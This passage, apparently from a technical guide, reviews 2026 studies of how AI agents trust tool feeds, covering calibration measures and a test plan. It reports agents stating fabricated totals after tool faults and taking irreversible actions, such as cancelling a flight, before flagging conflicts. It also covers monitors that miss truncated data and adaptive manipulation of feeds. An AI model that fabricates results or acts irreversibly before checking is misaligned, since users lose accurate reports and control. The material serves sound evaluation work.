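These scores give a rough idea of how reliable a search tool must be to be worth using. If a fraction *c* of questions get only misleading pages and the rest get correct ones, Qwen breaks even with having no evidence when

44.8(1 − c) + 4.7c = 22.3

This gives a *c* of about 56%. For GPT-4o, *c* is only about 21%, because GPT-4o answers far more questions from memory and so has more correct answers to lose.

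The irrelevant pages were a severe test, but Qwen also did badly when it received pages on the right topic that lacked the answer. It scored 9.5, less than half its score without evidence. When only the first search returned misleading results and later ones were correct, its score recovered to 39.1, so the main danger was a feed that stayed wrong.

An agent can score low here because it ran out of steps rather than because it relied on false information. With misleading pages, GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its eight allowed steps, so this may have happened often. Running out of steps is less harmful than a confident error, because the user can see that something went wrong.

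Zhang and colleagues also tested a check that repeated each query and rejected inconsistent results. When corruption was heavy, the check rejected nearly all the false results on Qwen, but the final answers improved only modestly. After rejecting its evidence, the agent had only its memory to use, which was often wrong. Detecting a bad feed helps much more if the agent has something better to use.

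### Faults that produce no error message

Many bad results come from ordinary breakdowns, such as a locked database or a query that returns half its rows. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks using real files, databases and a local web server. The researchers injected nine kinds of fault across 2,100 runs and sorted the outcomes into correct answers, honest failures and fabrications, which were answers that stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact.

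The share of fabrications ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, but the kind of fault explained more of the variation than the model did. To confirm this, the researchers corrupted the same step of the same tasks in three ways.

| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
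| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

In one run with incomplete data, the agent received only half of the rows. It added them correctly and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. "Fabrication" is a harsh word for that, but a user could not tell this total from one based on all the rows.

Telling agents never to invent data reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% across all faults, but it didn't help when data was incomplete, where the rate was 38% before and 40% after. An agent can't disclose missing rows it hasn't noticed. When the researchers removed the agents' reasoning before acting, overall fabrication rose to 25.6%.

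Kaynar and colleagues had more success with a monitor that combined a second, stronger model with ordinary code. The code checked whether the numbers in an answer appeared in the tools' output and recalculated some totals. With the monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%.

This check also missed most of the incomplete data, and fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor ran only after an error message, which a truncated result doesn't produce. Even when it did run, a total of the surviving rows matched the tool's output. A separate count of the expected rows would be a better check, just as the flow readings at Texas City were more useful than another look at the level transmitter.

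### Knowing when not to act

An agent should stop when a conflict makes acting unsafe, but not so readily that it becomes useless. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests both requirements with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and abstain in the other, by refusing or asking for clarification. In one pair, the agent has to confirm that a policy file is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. In the version where it should abstain, the file is labelled 2024 but the official registry gives 2025.

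An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses would be right on half of the individual tasks but would score 0% on pairs. An agent that guesses, acting with probability *p* regardless of the task, gets both halves of a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best paired accuracy of the 17 models, at 59.5%, with Claude Opus 4.7 nearly level at 59.4%. Gemini acted correctly on 90.5% of the tasks where it should act and abstained on 65.4% of the others, while Opus acted correctly on 76.5% and abstained on 79.0%. A company that mainly fears needless halts might therefore prefer Gemini, and one that mainly fears irreversible mistakes might prefer Opus.

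Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight categories, with an average paired accuracy of 28% and a best score of 40%. Tasks for which the agent lacked a necessary tool were the easiest, at 67%. On the conflicting-evidence tasks, models usually acted correctly when the sources agreed, but often went ahead when the sources conflicted. In the three categories where the problem emerges during the task, 74% of the failures to abstain came after the problem had appeared in a tool's output.

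In the worst and rarest failure, which Liu and colleagues call post-hoc abstention, an agent acts first and then tells the user it has declined. It occurred in 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which the agent should have abstained. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. A tester who read only the final message would count such a run as a success, so the researchers also checked the log for actions that changed something.

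Developers could prevent some of these cases by withholding tools that take irreversible actions until the agent has finished its checks. The models themselves did not seem to distinguish between tasks that involved changing something and tasks that involved only a report. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of the first kind and 61.8% of the second.

The benchmark defines abstaining narrowly. An agent could fail for finishing a report, even if the report clearly described the conflict, which is a reasonable default for a news summary. The benchmark also leaves out conservative action, such as making a draft booking that the user can still cancel.

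### Results for newer models

Most of these experiments used small or older models, so Yang and colleagues repeated the search test with four stronger ones, on 90 questions.

| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These rates are lower than the averages for the original 14 models, but the samples are small. The true override rate for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, could plausibly be from 14% to 55%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and these figures may not apply to them.

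Newer models have not always been better at abstaining. On the paired tasks, GPT-5 scored 49.6%, GPT-5.1 scored 40.6%, and GPT-5.5 scored 52.5%. DeepSeek's score fell from 41.4% to 36.9% between versions 3.2 and 4. The Claude and Gemini models improved, mainly because they abstained more reliably. These mixed results don't justify assuming that the leading models of late 2026 have solved the problem, or that they have the same weaknesses as their predecessors.

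### From the laboratory to deployed agents

An adoption rate measures how often agents accept a falsehood after a feed returns one, but the experiments don't show how often feeds go wrong in practice. If 1 search in 1,000 returned a plausible falsehood and agents adopted 68% of these falsehoods, about 7 answers in 10,000 would be false for this reason. The same agent would give false answers far more often on a topic where someone was publishing false pages.

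The search test may also be harsher than ordinary use, because the researchers tried to remove the true answer from every result. On the real web, some pages would usually still be right, so the agent could see that its sources conflict. In other ways the tests are easier than ordinary use, because the tasks are short and mistakes harm nobody.

The software around a model also affects its behavior. In Gurram's experiment, Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs under one interface and 93.5% under another. A company therefore can't infer its own agent's reliability from a published table. It has to inject faults into the agent it uses, with its own prompts, tools and permissions, and run the test many times to rule out rare failures. An agent that fails in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent runs without a failure. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% with the same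 confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

That calculation assumes the tests are a fair sample of the faults the agent will meet, which is not true of manipulation. In all these experiments, as in the intrusion-detector study, the researchers decided in advance how to corrupt the feeds, whereas a real manipulator can adapt to the agent's responses. Average rates also don't show how much cases differ. Agents adopted 13% of the false results for addition but 57% of those for logarithms, and a manipulator who can choose the case will choose one where the agent is easier to mislead. Testers who can adapt in the same way would give a better estimate of the risk, but their failure to mislead the agent would rule out only the methods they tried.

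## Measuring whether trust in feeds is calibrated

An adoption rate shows how often an agent accepts false data, but an agent can also distrust good data, or state a doubt and then ignore it. Testers therefore have three questions to answer:

- Does stated trust match how often a feed is right? Among readings that an agent gives a 0.9 probability of being right, about 90% should prove right.
- Does trust separate good readings from bad ones? The readings that prove right should have received more trust than those that prove wrong.
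- Do the agent's actions follow its stated trust? A controller that gives a gauge a 60% chance of being right should not fill an acid tank on that gauge alone.

An agent can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

### One agent, several scores

Suppose a tester asks an agent how likely each of 100 gauge readings is to be right, then checks each one by measuring the level by hand. The agent says 0.9 every time, but only 70 of the readings are right.

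A reliability diagram plots stated trust on the horizontal axis and the share of readings that were right on the vertical axis. With perfect calibration, every point is on the diagonal. This agent's only point, at 0.9 across and 0.7 up, is below the diagonal because the agent is overconfident. Weather forecasters also use reliability diagrams, as in *Skill and reliability of seasonal forecasts for the Chinese energy sector* (2017).

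The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram as a single number. The tester sorts the readings into bins by stated trust and finds the gap in each bin between the average trust and the share of readings that were right. The ECE is the average of these gaps, with fuller bins given more weight. If all the readings fall in one bin, with an average trust of 0.9 and a share of 0.7 that were right, the ECE is 0.2.

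The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right reading and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Saying 0.9 scores

0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25

If a feed is right 70% of the time, an agent that always reports 0.7 confidence in it would have an expected Brier score of 0.21, and no other fixed number would do better. An agent that believes 0.7 therefore can't expect to improve its score by claiming 0.9. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) says that Brier proposed the score partly because forecasters could not game it.

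Always saying 0.7 is perfectly calibrated here, but it doesn't help an agent choose between feeds. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about constant forecasts in general. Suppose 50 of the readings came from a new gauge, which was right 45 times, and 50 from an old gauge, which was right 25 times. The table compares four ways of trusting them. The last column, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right reading received more trust than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means that trust does not separate right readings from wrong ones.

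| Trust in the new gauge | Trust in the old gauge | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.74 |

The agent that says 0.99 and 0.95 has the worst Brier score, but a designer can repair it by reading its 0.99 as 0.9 and its 0.95 as 0.5. No such conversion can help an agent that says 0.7 about everything. The Brier score mixes the two problems, though the tester can separate them. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) gives the standard split:

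Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Calibration error is the average squared gap between trust and accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of readings that are right. That share is 0.7 here, so uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between readings given different levels of trust. The score is calibration error plus uncertainty minus resolution. Assigning a trust of 0.9 to every reading gives 0.04 + 0.21 − 0 = 0.25, while assigning 0.9 to some and 0.5 to others gives 0 + 0.21 − 0.04 = 0.17.

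A risk–coverage curve shows how much an agent can reduce errors by accepting only the readings it trusts most. It plots the error rate among accepted readings against the share accepted, starting with the most trusted. Accepting only the new gauge gives 50% coverage with a 10% error rate, while accepting both gauges gives full coverage with a 30% error rate. An agent that trusts both gauges equally can only choose readings at random, so its error rate is 30% at any coverage. Lin and colleagues caution that the curve doesn't account for the problems caused by stopping halfway through a task.

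The ECE depends on the bins. If an agent assigns 0.6 confidence to readings that are right 80% of the time and 0.8 to an equal number that are right 60% of the time, one wide bin gives an ECE of 0 and two narrow bins give 0.2. Small samples also make the estimates imprecise. With 70 right readings out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 78%, so a diagram with ten points needs about 1,000 readings for even this much precision at each point.

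Calibrated trust in each feed doesn't determine how much to trust several together. When a task needs two feeds that are each right 90% of the time, both are right 81% of the time if they fail independently, but 90% of the time if they always fail together. Lin and colleagues prove the same point about the steps of an agent's task. In their experiments with four models, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

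### Memory against tools

A model that follows a tool half the time when it contradicts the model's memory may do so exactly when the tool is right or exactly when it is wrong. *MemToC*, published in August 2026, distinguished these cases by checking both the tool's result and the model's memory against the truth. Each model answered 542 factual questions without a tool, giving a best guess if unsure, and then answered each question again with a right or wrong tool result. The table shows what a model should do in each case and what four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did.

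| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Memory right | Give the correct answer | Keep the remembered answer (models did so in 6.5–17.1% of cases) |
| Memory wrong | Follow the tool (86.0–93.1%) | Report the conflict and abstain (models repeated the tool's answer in 78.4–86.0% of cases) |

The models followed the tool almost regardless of whether it was right. Two people read 120 responses that repeated a wrong tool result and found none that mentioned the disagreement. In a single test, a 70-billion-parameter model did only a little better, keeping its right answer in 21% of cases. Small changes in the wording of the instructions changed the share of right answers a given model kept by 7 to 15 percentage points, enough to reverse the models' ranking.

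The researchers then trained the models to choose better. They counted training as a success only if a model kept more of its right answers without following correct tools less often. Training on example answers succeeded with Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b, which kept right answers 14 and 17 points more often. Mistral-7B kept right answers 42 points more often, but it also followed correct tools 28 points less often and abstained after a tool error 58 points less often. Training had made it less likely to use any tool result. It therefore failed the researchers' test, though it would have ranked first if they had measured only resistance to false results.

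### Search raises confidence and code lowers it

A tool can also change how sure an agent is of its own answer. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, without tools, with tools, and after training in tool use. The table gives the model's average stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

| Tool and questions | No tool | Tool | Tool and training |
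|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, factual questions | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Code, mathematics problems | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The researchers suggest that search raises confidence because it nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question, while faulty code often produces an error message. But even with code, the model was about 90% sure of wrong answers. The study also did not test corrupted tools. A corrupted code executor can return a wrong number without an error message, and Yang and colleagues found that agents often adopt such numbers.

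Xuan and colleagues next trained search agents to state their confidence more accurately. One version of the training gave 1 point for a right answer and subtracted the squared error in the stated confidence. With zero confidence, a right answer earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong one, so a model that states zero confidence has no incentive to answer correctly. On the factual questions, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but accuracy also fell, from 43% to 22%.

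Their preferred version gives every right answer at least 1 point and every wrong answer at most 0. ECE fell less, to 0.30, while accuracy rose slightly to 45.5%. On a separate set of factual questions, ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.19 and AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.76, so the agent's confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A similar method helped with code, but ECE stayed above 0.5 on competition mathematics. All the models had 3 to 7 billion parameters.

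### Warnings that agents don't use

Designers might hope to make an agent's trust in a feed more accurate by telling the agent when the feed is likely to be wrong. Wang and Vemuri (2026) offered such a warning in *When the Tool Decides* to agents that had to assign research papers to subjects. The agents had the help of a graph neural network, a program that makes predictions from links such as citations. One tool call returned the network's prediction, and another returned a score that was higher when the prediction was more likely to be wrong.

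Agents could make up to six calls, but in 83% of cases Qwen2.5-7B made only one, to read the prediction, and never checked the warning. Its answers matched the network's predictions 98% to 99% of the time. This reliance made it less accurate on papers whose neighbours mostly shared their subject, where it was right 71% of the time, compared with 81% for an agent that looked up the neighbours' subjects instead.

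Agents need to know when to distrust the network, not just distrust it more often. Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B agreed with it only 53% and 60% of the time, and were less accurate than the network as a result. Wang and Vemuri also tested rules for when to switch away from the network, based on signs such as its confidence. The best rule achieved at most a third of the accuracy gain possible with perfect switching. A designer can at least make sure an agent sees a warning by attaching it to the prediction, but the warning has to be informative.

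An agent may also see reliability information and fail to use it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave models two conflicting reports, one from a source right 7 times out of 8 and one from a source right 4 times out of 8. They then swapped the track records and changed nothing else. Without other evidence, the odds are 7 to 1 in favour of the better source, so a model should switch to the other report after the swap.

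| Model | Identified the better source | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

Asking a model which source is better would therefore have revealed almost nothing about which one it would follow. Adding a rule for weighing the evidence to an organised list of the facts made two other Qwen models 39 and 47 points more responsive to the swap. The scenarios were artificial, but the test can be run without knowing which report is true. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) uses 36 pairs of histories, some of which should change how far a model relies on a partner and some of which, as a control, should not. Without the control pairs, a model that reacted to every change would look well calibrated.

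A source's reliability can also be given only as a label. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards an answer even when the prompt described its source as right 0% of the time, a label that should have made the answer less believable.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, distinguish judging sources poorly from failing to act on those judgements. They asked 13 models to rate news sources, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with published reliability scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. How much the models changed their answers had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings. The models therefore had both problems, and better information about sources would fix only the first.

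### Whether actions follow stated trust

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models become more cautious when mistakes cost more. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and declining to answer scored 0. With confidence *c*, answering is worthwhile only if

c ≥ λ ÷ (1 + λ)

When a mistake costs 10 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. Policy consistency is the share of a model's decisions that follow this rule, given its stated confidence. On a very difficult exam with penalties of 10 or more, policy consistency ranged from 12% to 62% across ten models, because the models answered almost every question regardless of the penalty.

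A simple program improved all ten models' results by applying the rule to their stated confidence. GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. Designers may therefore get better results if the agent reports its trust and ordinary code decides when to stop.

Policy consistency can't replace calibration, since an agent that is always certain and always answers is perfectly consistent. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the highest consistency of the ten models but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.73.

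Other evidence suggests that confidence does influence what models do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) supports this with experiments on whether models answer or abstain. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that stated confidence predicts whether a model will stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Both results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, because a model can be readier to answer when it is more confident and still fail to require more confidence before answering when mistakes have more serious consequences.

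### What a good score can miss

Manipulation is usually too rare to affect an average. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 readings are right, and 10 of the 100 wrong ones are the result of manipulation. An agent that gives every reading a probability of 0.99 has an ECE of zero, yet it trusts each manipulated reading almost completely. Testers have to insert false readings and score them separately. The right level of trust depends on how common bad readings are, so an agent that is calibrated for ordinary use will look overconfident if ECE is computed on a mixture in which half the readings are false.

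A manipulator can also choose which reading to corrupt. Suppose a price feed is right 999 times in 1,000. If the one wrong price is used for a $10 million loan and the others for loans of $1,000 each, about 91% of the money depends on the wrong price. Weighting each reading by the money at stake would expose this. But a manipulator can plan around any fixed score, so testers should keep some of their cases secret and change them.

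Feeds and agents both change after testing. If a feed's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% and the agent's confidence in it stays at 0.9, the agent's Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.33. The agent can also change while the feed stays the same, if a company updates the model behind it. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that such updates can alter calibration, and that calibration measured on general questions may not carry over to specialised subjects.

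Sometimes nobody learns the true value. If a controller rejects a gauge's reading and closes the valve, the actual level at that moment may go unrecorded. Treating the majority of the feeds as correct would overrate feeds that share an error, so testers should check a random sample of readings by hand, including some from times when the feeds agreed.

### What 3,000 trials without a failure show

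A tester who sees no failures can still calculate how high the failure rate might be. If an agent fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence, after 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in those trials raises the limit to about 1 in 630.

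Many published test sets are too small to confirm that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that produces harmful outputs at that rate has a 73% chance of producing none of them on a 313-prompt test.

The rule requires independent trials that resemble real use. Running 100 tasks 30 times each gives 3,000 runs, but if the outcome depends mostly on the task, they may provide little more information about new tasks than 100 trials would, and the limit would then be 3%. *Physical AI* (2026) warns similarly about robot trials that share equipment or operators. Companies also count different things. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), one OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks and allowed up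 to 30 attempts at each. A "0%" result therefore can't be compared directly between the two.

Testers can also estimate the chance of meeting a kind of failure they have not yet seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) covers this problem. The classic method, Good–Turing estimation, divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of cases tested. If 12 types appeared once each in 3,000 cases, about 0.4% of future cases would show a new type. This method also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the tests, and someone manipulating a feed has a strong incentive to make them differ.

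### A test plan from published measures

A company can build a test plan from published measures. It should keep separate results for each kind of feed, because search and code can affect confidence in opposite ways.

| Test | What a good result would justify | What to do after a poor result |
|---|---|---|
| The same tasks with correct, misleading and no evidence (Zhang and colleagues) | Giving the agent the feed at all, if bad results are rare enough | Remove the feed or find a better one |
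| Right and wrong memory crossed with right and wrong tool results (*MemToC*) | Letting the agent choose between its memory and that tool on similar questions | Check the tool's results outside the agent |
| Swapped track records (Zhang, Jiang and Lu) | Giving the agent reliability records and expecting it to use them | Apply the records in ordinary code |
| Reliability diagram and ECE | Reading stated trust as a probability | Convert the stated values using the test results |
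| AUROC and risk–coverage curve | Setting a trust level below which a person takes over | Choose cases for review by some other sign |
| Policy consistency at several penalties (Wang and colleagues) | Letting a calibrated agent decide when to stop | Have ordinary code apply the cutoff |
| Paired tasks (Liu and colleagues) | Letting the agent handle similar conflicts without approval for each action | Require approval before irreversible actions |
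| 3,000 independent trials without a failure | Claiming a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for cases like those tested | Fix the cause and start again with new cases |

The tests with false evidence come first because an agent that does worse with a feed than without it gains nothing from a well-chosen cutoff. Policy consistency comes after the calibration tests because it is meaningful only if the stated confidence is meaningful. The company should repeat the plan whenever it changes the model, the prompts or a feed. Between changes, it should keep checking a random sample of readings by hand.
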